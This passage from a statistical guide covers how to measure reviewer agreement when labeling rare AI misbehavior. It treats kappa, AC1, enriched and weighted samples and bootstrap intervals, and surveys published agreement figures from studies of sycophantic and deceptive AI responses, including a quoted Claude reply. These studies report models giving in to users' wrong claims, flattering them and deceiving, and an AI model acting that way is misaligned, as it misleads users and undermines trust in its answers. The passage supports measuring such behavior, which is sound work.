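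Adding AC1 to a report does little harm if the report also includes kappa and the four cells of the table. *ragR* (2026), which describes software for testing AI systems that retrieve documents, presents AC1 and kappa as complementary because the few items in the rarer category largely determine kappa, while AC1 stays near raw agreement. Hoek and Scholman recommend publishing the full table whichever coefficient a team prefers. Replacing kappa with AC1 because kappa came out low is harder to justify, since AC1 measures something different and the team would be choosing what to measure after seeing the kappa result.

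### Why kappa's verbal scale does not fit

Many papers describe agreement scores in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". The cutoffs are arbitrary even for kappa, but a kappa of 0 always means that the reviewers agree no more than they would if they labeled independently. The AC1 of reviewers who label independently depends on how often they flag. It is 0 when they flag half of the conversations and 0.97 when they flag 1.5%. At any flag rate below 8%, two reviewers who flag at random can expect an "almost perfect" AC1.

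Vach and Gerke therefore say that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, but the practice is common. Wongpakaran and colleagues applied it in 2013. For the same diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, one pair of raters had "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.57) and "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.75).

*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models locate events in videos, is a recent example. A second annotator repeated the project's quality checks, in most of which the material had been rated acceptable. The paper reports AC1 values between 0.78 and 0.95 and describes them as "substantial to near-perfect agreement" on the Landis and Koch scale. The lowest value was for surgery videos, where raw agreement was 83%. If the annotators had only two options, acceptable or not, those two figures imply an alpha between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how the paper rounded them, which would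 be "slight" or "fair" on the same scale.

Vach and Gerke leave open the possibility of a separate scale for AC1, and Hoek and Scholman suggest stricter cutoffs than for kappa. A single stricter cutoff would not work for rare labels, because when reviewers flag at random, AC1 depends on how often they flag. It is 0.78 when they flag 10% of conversations, 0.90 at 5% and 0.98 at 1%. The cutoffs would have to change with the flag rate, and at 1% they would all have to fit between 0.98 and 1.

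## How should the conversations for an agreement study be chosen?

No coefficient can make up for a sample that contains almost none of the behavior. If 0.1% of conversations contain the behavior, a random sample of 1,000 contains one case on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. A team would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find 100 cases.

### How much a random sample can show

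In the rare-behavior example, the positive agreement of 0.33 depends only on the 25 conversations that at least one reviewer flagged. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) proposes a way to calculate a margin of error for F1, which also works for positive agreement because the two have the same formula. Both reviewers flagged 5 of the 25 conversations, so the Jaccard coefficient, J, is 0.20. Because J is an ordinary proportion, the standard Wilson interval applies and gives a 95% range of 0.09 to 0.39. Converting each end with 2J/(1 + J) gives an interval for positive agreement of 0.16 to 0.56.

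The reviewers might therefore match on anywhere from one flag in six to more than half of them. Reading more conversations that nobody flags would not narrow this range. If the reviewers read 4,000 conversations and the same pattern held, with 20 shared flags among 100 flagged conversations, the interval would still run from 0.24 to 0.45.

A team should plan its sample around the number of flagged conversations it needs, not the total number it will read. AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible*, a blog post on a website that promotes AC1, argues that kappa can make it impossible to plan a sample size because, however many items two reviewers label, some pattern of labels gives kappa a standard error above 0.31. This worst case fits a sample that keeps growing without gaining any flags. With one shared flag and one disputed flag, the formula that Lam and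 colleagues use gives positive agreement a standard error of 0.314 regardless of how many conversations go unflagged, and kappa nearly equals positive agreement in such a table. If flags keep arriving at a steady rate, the standard error shrinks as the sample grows.

### Bootstrap intervals and where they fail

The bootstrap is another common way to get an interval. A computer draws 1,000 conversations at random from the 1,000 in the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each conversation keeps both reviewers' labels. The computer recalculates the coefficient, repeats this a thousand times or more, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For positive agreement in the rare-behavior example, that range is roughly 0.09 to 0.55.

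Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested this procedure on simulated labels. The intervals for Fleiss' kappa and alpha contained the true value close to 95% of the time. However, their category probabilities ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the result is little evidence that the intervals would be as reliable for a label that reviewers give to 1.5% of conversations.

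They also tried the bootstrap that Krippendorff proposed for alpha, available as an add-on for the statistics programs SAS and SPSS. With 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. This bootstrap recalculates the observed disagreement in each new sample but holds the expected disagreement fixed. On a rare label, the expected disagreement depends on a handful of flags and can change a lot from sample to sample.

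Even the standard bootstrap fails when there are almost no positives, because it can only reuse conversations that are already in the sample. Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 conversations and both flag only the same one. About 37% of the bootstrap samples leave that conversation out, which makes positive agreement undefined. In the rest, positive agreement is 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, even though a single match is weak evidence that the reviewers always agree. *Evaluation of Jackknife and Bootstrap for Defining Confidence Intervals* describes the same problem with a related measure of agreement, where the interval from the standard formula shrank to a single point at 1 when a sample missed the rare mismatches. Bootstrap intervals also missed the true value more often when agreement was high.

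Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow in simulated data sets of up to 100 items. They recommend a Bayesian interval, which adds one to each of the table's four cells and then calculates which true rates are plausible given those counts. In the rare-behavior example, this interval runs from 0.16 to 0.55, almost the same as the transformed Wilson interval. For the two reviewers with a single shared flag, it runs from 0.17 to 0.95, which much better reflects what one match can show.

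### Balanced samples and realistic samples

Teams get more positives by using an *enriched sample*, in which they deliberately over-represent likely positives, because better formulas can't add any. They might run a keyword search or an AI monitor over all their traffic, then take a large part of the sample from the conversations it flags.

The University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* (2003) recommends equal numbers of positives and negatives because balance raises kappa for the same raw agreement, but it accepts ratios of up to about 2 to 1.

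Enriching a sample with the misbehavior is useful because reviewers see more of it, so the study collects more evidence about their flags. A higher kappa is a poor reason to choose a sample, and kappa from a balanced sample does not describe ordinary traffic. For example, the reviewers of fixed skill described earlier had a kappa of 0.80 on a balanced sample but 0.42 at a prevalence of 1%.

Because kappa depends on prevalence, Thompson and Walter instead advise running a reliability study in a population where the condition is about as common as it will be when people use the labels in practice. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, likewise warn that nonrandom sampling can substantially bias the estimated agreement.

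A team can over-sample likely positives and still get an estimate that represents its traffic, if it knows each conversation's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards. Thompson and Walter's advice, taken literally, would instead have the team read about 1,000 conversations for every real case when the prevalence is 0.1%.

Medical researchers use a similar design when a test is expensive or unpleasant. They test all the patients who have a disease but only a sample of those who don't, then calculate what the results would have been in the whole group. *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* concludes that this design is most worthwhile when fewer than 10% of patients have the disease.

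### Weighting the sample back to ordinary traffic

Suppose a filter flags 1% of a company's conversations as suspicious. Two reviewers read 200 conversations chosen at random from the flagged ones and 800 chosen at random from the rest. In 100,000 of the company's conversations, the filter would flag 1,000 and leave 99,000. Each flagged conversation in the sample therefore stands for 1,000/200 = 5 conversations, and each of the others stands for 99,000/800 = 123.75.

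| | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Total read | Each stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out by the filter | 80 | 40 | 80 | 200 | 5 |
| Not picked out | 0 | 4 | 796 | 800 | 123.75 |

Assume that the splits, meaning the conversations that only one reviewer flags, fall evenly between the two reviewers. Adding the rows together without weights gives 80 shared flags and 44 splits, so

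positive agreement = 160 / (160 + 44) = 0.78

Kappa for this pooled table is 0.76. But 20% of the sample came from the filter, compared with 1% of the traffic. Multiplying each count by its weight gives the expected table for 100,000 ordinary conversations:

| | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out by the filter | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Not picked out | 0 | 495 | 98,505 |
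| All traffic | 400 | 695 | 98,905 |

positive agreement = 800 / (800 + 695) = 0.535

Each reviewer flags about 0.75% of traffic. If they flagged independently at that rate, they would disagree on 1,484 conversations, so

kappa = 1 − 695 / 1,484 = 0.532

The pooled figures suggest that more than three quarters of each reviewer's flags match, but only slightly more than half would match in ordinary traffic. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2020) develops a method of estimating kappa from the sampling design for a study of the Italian research assessments, where the items compared were also a sample from a larger population.

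### Why the sample outside the filter must be large

In the weighted table, 71% of the disagreement comes from four conversations outside the filter. They represent 495 of the 695 disagreements expected in traffic, and the 40 disagreements inside the filter represent the other 200.

The weighted result is therefore sensitive to the number of splits found outside the filter. One fewer would raise positive agreement to 0.58, and one more would lower it to 0.49. The Wilson interval for 4 splits in 800 conversations runs from 0.19% to 1.28%, so even if every other number in the table were exact, positive agreement could be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.67.

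The zero in the table is uncertain too. When reviewers find no shared flags in 800 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 800, using a common rule of thumb for the 95% upper limit. That would add about 370 shared flags per 100,000 conversations, nearly as many as the 400 inside the filter, and raise positive agreement considerably.

A bootstrap for an enriched sample should resample each group separately and then apply the weights. But the original sample has no shared flags from outside the filter, so no bootstrap sample could have any either, and the interval would not account for the possibility that they exist.

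Reading more conversations inside the filter would help much less than reading more outside it. Positive agreement inside the filter is 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.85, so that estimate is already fairly precise. If the reviewers read 8,000 conversations outside the filter and disagreed on 40, the uncertainty from those disagreements would shrink, leaving overall positive agreement between 0.48 and 0.59.

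Estimates of how often a rare label occurs can remain very uncertain even after people have checked thousands of conversations. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used one AI model to label conversations on the software site GitHub as toxic or not, and a second to flag the labels most likely to be wrong. People then checked 4,800 conversations that the first model had labeled non-toxic and the second had not flagged. Four were toxic, or 0.083%, with a 95% interval of 0.023% to 0.213%. The upper limit is about nine times the lower one.

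A filter that gives each item a probability lets researchers divide the items into more groups. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used an AI model to search police reports of car crashes for mentions of pregnancy and harm to a fetus. Reviewers checking the model's hits focused on those scored between 0.30 and 0.95, where its classifications were least certain. They read only 100 hits above that range and 25 below it. The paper lists each group's weight and applies the weights to every rate it reports.

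This design saves effort where the answers are obvious, but it requires care with the weights. If a small group in the sample represents a large share of the population, one unexpected label in that group can change the result, as the four splits do here.

### Balanced validation samples in recent AI studies

Several AI studies from 2026 over-sampled rare labels when comparing an AI classifier with people, or people with one another. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI behaviors that might cause psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or encouraging users to replace human relationships. The researchers used prompts designed to elicit these behaviors, but only 2.7% of their 373,873 AI-generated labels were positive. For validation, they chose 644 responses using a mix of class balancing and stratification (sampling separately from different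 groups), and one person gave 2,959 labels to these responses.

The AI and human labels agreed 92.4% of the time. Akpinar and colleagues caution that this describes agreement under targeted sampling, not accuracy across the whole collection. In the full collection, someone who labeled everything negative would match 97.3% of the AI labels. The 92.4% match may still be the better result, but the two percentages are not comparable because the targeted sample had many more positives.

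In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) studied how often AI agents interrupt users with questions. They used a classifier to separate optional questions from required ones and from messages that asked for nothing. Two people labeled 100 messages, sampled by subject area and by the classifier's label, and agreed on 90%, with a kappa of 0.84 and a bootstrap interval of 0.73 to 0.92. Zhang and colleagues also say explicitly that the agreement "describes this stratified sample", rather than accuracy weighted by how common each label is. The interval likewise covers only chance variation within a sample of this composition, not the difference between that sample and the agents' ordinary messages.

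Balancing the sample across labels can also keep easy agreement on a dominant label from inflating raw agreement, but it usually raises kappa. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had three people decide whether users' messages to a chatbot were collaborative or merely gave it orders. They balanced 100 messages across the classifier's two labels and three tasks to keep easy agreement from inflating the result. Fleiss' kappa was 0.51, which may be higher than it would be on the full set of messages.

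*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with Claude might disempower users, validated its classifier on 50 conversations chosen across levels of predicted severity because serious cases were rare. The paper argues that even a few confirmed positives are reassuring, since a classifier prone to false alarms would have wrongly flagged many conversations when it scanned the larger data set. This argument is reasonable for false alarms, but it doesn't show how many cases the classifier missed. Estimating that takes a large sample of conversations the classifier rated harmless.

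### What to publish

An agreement report should include the full two-by-two table of the reviewers' labels for each group in the sample. It should count conversations that only the first reviewer flagged separately from those that only the second flagged, because 20 of each call for a different remedy than 40 from one reviewer. A pooled kappa alone doesn't show which disagreements came from ordinary traffic and which came from conversations that a filter had already marked as suspicious.

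The report should also give the sampling weights, or the size of each group in the traffic and in the sample so that readers can calculate them. It should describe the filter and the period or product that the traffic came from. Without this information, nobody can work out what the agreement would be at a different prevalence or compare it with another team's result.

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) used an AI judge to decide whether models' claims about users had any basis in what the users had revealed. To check the judge, a person labeled 400 claims, 100 from each of the judge's four categories, in shuffled order and without seeing the judge's labels. Kappa was 0.90 for the yes-or-no question of whether a claim went too far.

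Sun and colleagues published the full table of matches and mismatches, along with how often the judge used each category in the full collection. Weighting the 400 claims by those shares gives a kappa of 0.89. The weighting barely changes kappa because the judge labeled about 42% of all claims as going too far, so the balanced sample was similar to the full collection. For a behavior found in 0.1% of conversations, the same calculation could change the conclusion.

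Finally, each coefficient needs an interval. Zapf and colleagues point out that medical reporting guidelines already require one. For an enriched sample, the main interval should be for the weighted estimate, calculated by a method that allows for cells with few or no conversations. In the worked example, a team could report a positive agreement of 0.80 (interval 0.73 to 0.85) inside the filter and 0.535 across all traffic. It should add that uncertainty from four conversations alone means the figure for all traffic could lie between 0.35 and 0.67.

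## What agreement have studies of AI deception and sycophancy found?

People who label AI responses for sycophancy reach kappas from about 0.3 to 0.9, depending mainly on what they have to decide. They agree closely on whether a model dropped a correct answer after a user proposed a wrong one, and much less on whether it softened its criticism. Published kappas for deception cover a similar range. Nearly all of this evidence comes from test prompts. In the sycophancy studies that allow an estimate, between a quarter and two thirds of the labels were positive, and none of the evidence shows how well reviewers agree when the behavior is rare.

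### Agreement between people on sycophancy

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) found the closest agreement in *Talked Out of the Truth*, a study of models that reason about images. They asked each question once without pressure, then again with a message asserting a wrong answer. Three of the authors labeled the same random sample of 200 responses, judging whether the model had given in, both in its final answer and in the reasoning it wrote beforehand. On the reasoning, each pair agreed on 93% to 96% of responses, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. The figures for the final answer were almost the same.

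Islam and colleagues don't report what share of all labels in the sample were positive, but their other numbers imply it was about a third. For each pair of annotators, they report how many responses both annotators labeled as having sycophantic reasoning: 60, 61 and 67. The first pair disagreed on 12 of the 200 responses, so their positive agreement is 120 / (120 + 12) = 0.91. Positive agreement for the other two pairs is 0.90 and 0.94.

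These figures are high partly because annotators could check whether the model had moved toward the user's wrong answer. They saw that answer, the correct answer and the model's original response. They had also worked on the study, and outsiders with only the written instructions might agree less.

Personal advice has no correct answer to compare responses with. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. Two annotators labeled 100 AI responses for three behaviors: validating the writer, giving criticism indirectly, and accepting the writer's framing of the situation. The sample covered four models and the full range of an AI judge's scores, and the annotators didn't know which model wrote each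 response.

Klem and Peters published both annotators' flag rates, so anyone can reconstruct the four cells of the agreement table. For indirect criticism, one annotator flagged 26 responses, the other flagged 30, and they disagreed on 26. This means 30 of their 56 flags matched, which gives a positive agreement of 30/56 = 0.54.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* also used scenarios from the forum, but judged each response only on whether it suggested that the user did anything wrong. If it didn't, it counted as sycophantic. This can be hard to judge. In one scenario, a traveler leaves a friend stuck in an airport for 17 hours and goes to a hotel. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the traveler wasn't wrong to leave, but that the friend's distress was understandable and staying for part of the time might have been better. The study's AI judge labeled this reply as suggesting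 wrongdoing, but a careful person could easily disagree.

Pairs of annotators in that study agreed on 75.2% of 300 responses, which the researchers spread evenly across models and scenarios. The paper doesn't report kappa between people. Its comparison with the AI judge implies that the labels split about evenly. If each person's labels did too, kappa between people was about 0.50.

The research assistants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* had a more factual task. They read 160 conversations, ten from each of 16 decision tasks, and marked which arguments from a prepared list the chatbot had raised. In a task about how much work to take on, one argument was that the pay amounted to a high hourly wage. The study calculated sycophancy from whether the arguments raised favored the user's initial leaning. Two assistants read each conversation and agreed on 72.9% of the 1,360 items they both labeled.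 They answered "yes" 31.2% of the time, which implies a kappa of about 0.37 and a positive agreement of about 0.57.

In the table, "about" marks values calculated from other published figures. The table also includes the pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, in which three annotators, two of them authors, labeled 48 synthetic interactions. The researchers had designed 14 of these as clear sycophancy and most of the others as cases that should not count as sycophancy.

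| Label | Items and people | Positive labels | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues: reasoning gives in to the user | 200 items, 3 people | about 34% | 93% to 96% | Kappa 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*: sycophantic | 48 items, 3 people | 14 of 48 by design | 86.1% | Alpha 0.67 | Not published |
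| Klem and Peters: accepts framing | 100 items, 2 people | 31% and 36% | 83% | Kappa 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Klem and Peters: validates | 100 items, 2 people | 63% and 58% | 79% | Kappa 0.56 | 0.83 |
| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*: suggests no wrongdoing | 300 items, 3 people each | about 50% | 75.2% | Kappa about 0.50 | about 0.75 |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*: raises an argument | 160 conversations, 2 people each | 31% | 72.9% | Kappa about 0.37 | about 0.57 |
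| Klem and Peters: criticizes indirectly | 100 items, 2 people | 26% and 30% | 74% | Kappa 0.36 | 0.54 |

Validation had higher positive agreement than framing but lower kappa. About 60% of the validation labels were positive, so chance would have produced many of the matches. Negative agreement was 0.73 for validation and 0.87 for framing.

### Finer distinctions lower agreement

The same annotators agree less on the kind or degree of sycophancy than on whether it is present. Islam and colleagues had them mark the stage of reasoning at which a model first gave way: describing the image, drawing a conclusion, expressing doubt, acknowledging the user's belief, or committing to an answer. When both annotators in a pair had called a response sycophantic, they chose the same stage only 55% to 62% of the time, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.46. Islam and colleagues therefore treat their results about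 these stages as exploratory.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar drop when annotators sorted responses into four classes according to whether they affirmed the user's actions. The annotators agreed on 49% of responses, with a kappa of 0.31. Most disagreements were between implicit affirmation and neutrality. When the researchers compared only the non-affirming and explicitly affirming labels, agreement rose to 84.4% and kappa to 0.67. This shows that people can tell the extremes apart, but a team labeling ordinary conversations also has to label the responses in between.

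Agreement can be even lower on rating scales. The assistants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also rated how flattering the chatbot was, from 1 to 9. Two assistants' ratings of the same conversation had a correlation of only 0.22, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation was 0.42 for ratings of how strongly the chatbot agreed with the user.

Despite this noise, the assistants' flattery ratings averaged 0.69 points higher for conversations in which the researchers had instructed the chatbot to make users feel confident about their initial leaning. An AI model's ratings differed by a similar 0.63 points. A single flattery rating is an unreliable measure of one conversation, but averaging tends to cancel out errors that don't favor either group.

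Dividing a judgment into steps doesn't guarantee that each step will be easier. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, annotators asked whether the user had expressed a belief or preference, whether the model had shifted toward it, and whether the shift had made the response less sound. The first question looks easiest, but it had the lowest alpha:

| Question | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
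| Did the user give a cue? | 80.6% | 0.46 |
| Did the response shift toward it? | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| Did the shift make the response less sound? | 87.5% | 0.72 |

A mild form of the kappa paradox is part of the reason. Most of the interactions contained a cue, so the labels for the first question were more lopsided than those for the third. If they had been as evenly divided, the same raw agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.57. The lopsidedness therefore accounts for about two fifths of the gap, and more frequent disagreement accounts for the rest.

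### Agreement between people and AI judges

Researchers usually have people label a few hundred responses to check whether they can trust an AI judge with thousands more. For example, *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) compared a judge based on GPT-4 with manual labels for a stratified sample of 500 responses to requests for advice. High agreement with a judge doesn't show how well people agree with one another, so the two kinds of result need separate tables.

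| Label | Judge compared with | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues: reasoning gives in to the user | Each of 3 people | 92.5% to 96.5% | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| Huang and colleagues: sycophantic advice | Manual labels | 86.4% | 0.73 | about 0.86 |
| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*: suggests no wrongdoing | Majority of 3 people | 81.5% | 0.63 | about 0.8 |
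| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*: raises an argument | Individual assistants | 79.0% | about 0.51 | about 0.66 |
| Klem and Peters: criticizes indirectly | Each of 2 people | 64% to 70% | 0.22 to 0.34 | 0.49 to 0.55 |
| Klem and Peters: validates | Each of 2 people | 66% to 67% | 0.26 to 0.27 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Klem and Peters: accepts framing | Each of 2 people | 59% to 64% | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.54 to 0.57 |

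The figures from Huang and colleagues imply that the labels in their sample were split about evenly. The paper also reports that 7.2% of cases were unclear. If the 86.4% agreement rate excludes those cases, counting them all as disagreements would lower it to about 80%.

In two of the studies, the judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another. This doesn't necessarily make it a better reviewer. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* compared its judge, GPT-4o, with the majority of three people, and a majority is more reliable than any one of its members. If people make mistakes independently, 75.2% agreement between pairs means that each is right about 85.5% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 94.3% of the time, and a fourth person of the same accuracy would match it on

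0.855 × 0.943 + 0.145 × 0.057 = 0.81

of responses. GPT-4o matched the majority on 81.5%, so by this estimate it was about as accurate as one more annotator.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared its AI judge with individual assistants, so the majority effect doesn't apply. The paper's explanation is that the judge was more accurate. Its figures would fit a judge that was right 93% of the time and assistants who were right 84% of the time, but they would also fit other combinations if the judge shared some of the assistants' mistakes.

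The judge in the study by Klem and Peters did much worse. It was also GPT-4o and followed the same instructions as the annotators, but it flagged 53% of responses as accepting the writer's framing, while the two annotators flagged 31% and 36%. Disagreement between the annotators doesn't explain the gap. On the 83 responses where they agreed, they flagged 25. The judge flagged 43, including 19 of those 25 and 24 that neither annotator had flagged.

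Klem and Peters used this judge to compare chatbots' consumer websites with the programming interfaces that developers use. If the judge over-flags responses from both sources to a similar degree, the comparison can still correctly show which source has the higher rate. But the rates, which reach 93% for framing on ChatGPT's website, are probably higher than people would have found.

Klem and Peters measured one kind of sycophancy without a judge. They gave the model the same conflict from each side, required a one-word verdict each time, and counted the model as sycophantic if it cleared both parties. This removes disagreement between reviewers, but it works only for questions with two opposing sides and a fixed set of answers.

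A panel of judges can agree well with people even if one of its members doesn't. Islam and colleagues used two main judges and brought in a third, Gemini 3 Flash, only when they disagreed. On its own, Gemini labeled the reasoning sycophantic in 83% of responses from Mistral Small 4, while the other two judges averaged 56%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini's rate was 31%, compared with 46% for the other two. The high kappas in the table therefore apply to the panel's combined labels. A team that used Gemini alone could have drawn different conclusions about which models were most sycophantic.

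### Deception

Some published agreement figures for deception are high, even though deception depends on intent and so should be harder to label than a changed answer. DECOR, a deception test with 600 scenarios, has kappas of 0.87 and 0.84, but only 0.55 for responses about education. Those responses may have been harder to judge, or most of them may have received the same label. Their flag rates would help show which explanation is right.

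SWE-DeceptionBench, a test of deception in software engineering, reports only raw agreement, of 92% and 90%. Those figures could mean anything from excellent agreement to no agreement beyond chance, depending on how many labels were positive. The table assumes that both reviewers flag at the same rate.

| Positive labels | Kappa at 92% agreement | Kappa at 90% agreement | Positive agreement at 92% | Positive agreement at 90% |
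|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Four Bridges reports an alpha of 0.71 from only 24 runs. With two reviewers and evenly divided yes-or-no labels, each additional disagreement among 24 items lowers alpha by about 0.08. If the reviewers had labeled one or two runs differently, the result could therefore have been poor or excellent instead of respectable.

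In *Confidently Deceptive*, kappas between judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.80. If the label is rare and the judges flag at similar rates, a kappa of 0.39 means that about two in five of one judge's flags match the other's, and 0.80 means that about four in five do. The paper also reports F1 for each label separately, so readers can see how well the judges matched on deception itself.

### Sensitive conversations and real use

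In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians who assessed its models' responses in sensitive conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Clinical judgments of this kind are different from labels for deception or sycophancy, but they show how far experts can differ about what a chatbot should have said. Their meaning again depends on how the labels divided:

| Division of labels | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Agreement on the less common label |
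|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| 80/20 | 68% | 0.09 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

If the labels split 80/20, then when one clinician gave a response the less common label, the chance that a colleague did too was at most 43%. The split can't have been much more lopsided, because each disagreement includes one use of the less common label. If two clinicians disagree on 23% to 29% of responses, that label must make up at least 11.5% to 14.5% of their labels. We therefore can't tell from OpenAI's figures how well clinicians would agree on a label that applies to one response in a thousand.

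Anthropic's study of disempowerment, *Who's in Charge?*, looked for much rarer cases in conversations with Claude. One of the severity levels it measured occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Only one person labeled the 50 conversations used to check its AI classifiers, so the study can't measure agreement between people. When a classifier and that person disagreed, nobody could tell whether the classifier was wrong or whether people would also disagree about the case.

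The validation also counted how often the classifier came within one severity level of the person's label. This is a reasonable check against large errors, such as calling a harmless conversation severe. But if the levels are none, mild, moderate and severe, two reviewers choosing at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. A classifier that called everything mild would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. It would score 75% in a sample divided equally among the four levels and almost 100% in ordinary traffic, without finding any severe cases.

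Agreement within one level also can't confirm a severe rate as low as 0.076%. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the classifier labeled one in ten of those severe, the errors would add 0.1 percentage points to the severe rate, more than doubling it. Each error would still count as agreement, because moderate and severe are neighboring levels. To check the rate, people would need to label a sample of the conversations the classifier called severe and a much larger sample of the rest, then count exact matches.

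### How little comes from ordinary conversations

None of the sycophancy studies randomly sampled ordinary conversations with AI systems. Islam and colleagues sampled at random from responses to messages written to mislead the model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* randomly sampled conversations from an experiment in which the researchers had told about half of the chatbots to be more supportive. The other studies used invented interactions, or scenarios and requests for advice chosen because they might lead a model to side with the user.

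How common the label is depends on how the model is accessed as well as on the prompts. On the same posts, Klem and Peters's judge labeled ChatGPT as accepting the writer's framing in 63% of responses through the programming interface and 93% on the website. The same two reviewers could label both sets equally accurately and still get different kappas, so even a study that used real users' prompts might not give the kappa for the product those users see.

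Enriched samples tend to raise kappa. In the study with the best result here, by Islam and colleagues, annotators agreed on about 94% of reasoning labels. Two independent reviewers would agree about that often if each were right 97% of the time on both sycophantic and other responses. If only 1% of responses were sycophantic, the same reviewers would have a kappa of about 0.23, and three quarters of their flags would be wrong. But responses in ordinary conversations may be easier to recognize as not sycophantic, and if the reviewers' specificity were 99.9% instead of 97%, their kappa would be about 0.88. A sample in which a third of the responses are sycophantic can't show which kappa is closer to the true value. Even 200 responses would include only about 130 that aren't sycophantic, all from conversations in which users were pressing the model to give in.

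## What level of agreement makes the labels usable?

No level of kappa makes labels fit for every purpose. Two reviewers' labels can be accurate enough to compare two AI models, yet give a misbehavior rate for either model that is off by a factor of three. The conventional cut-offs for kappa are the same whatever the labels are for, and the two best-known sets of cut-offs contradict each other.

### The conventional cut-offs

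| Kappa or alpha | Landis and Koch (1977) | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Reject |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Reject |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Reject |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Reject |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Reject below 0.667, otherwise draw only tentative conclusions |
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Reliable for most purposes |

The rare-behavior example, with a kappa of 0.32, is "fair" on one scale and unusable on the other. Different fields use different scales. According to Artstein and Poesio, medical researchers generally accept values above 0.4, while computational linguists aim for 0.8. They say that deciding what level of agreement is adequate for a given purpose is "little more than a black art".

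Landis and Koch divided the kappa scale into named ranges to describe the results of one example, in which two neurologists assessed patients for multiple sclerosis. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

Krippendorff's reason for the 0.80 cut-off came from content analysis, where researchers often test whether two hand-labeled variables are related, such as a news story's topic and tone. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the cut-off to his 1980 remark that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. Krippendorff proposed the lower limit cautiously. Artstein and Poesio note that he later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

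ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* summarizes Krippendorff's 2019 advice and adds that researchers should be stricter if a wrong result could endanger someone's life. It also explains an alpha of 0.80 as meaning that 80% of the data is coded better than chance, and compares an alpha of 0.50 to tossing a coin. Both explanations are wrong. Alpha isn't a share of the data, and two people tossing coins would have an alpha near 0.

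A study of a rare label may also be too small to show whether agreement meets any cut-off. ATLAS.ti recommends, as a rule of thumb, that each label be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. Two reviewers who each flag 1.5% of conversations at random would both flag 0.0225% of them, so they would need about 22,000 conversations to expect five chance agreements.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. For a rare behavior, it also depends on prevalence, because even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false flags than real cases. The calculations below use the earlier model of two equally accurate reviewers who make mistakes independently. In that model, kappa on a rare label is close to sensitivity multiplied by precision.

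### Estimating how often a behavior occurs

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains deception and each reviewer catches 90% of the real cases. A team wants the flag rate to be no more than 20% above the true rate. In 100,000 conversations there are 100 real cases, so a reviewer can flag at most 120. Ninety of those flags are correct, leaving at most 30 false flags among the 99,900 harmless conversations, or about 3 in 10,000.

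Reviewers who just meet this standard have a precision of 75%, so

kappa ≈ 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.67

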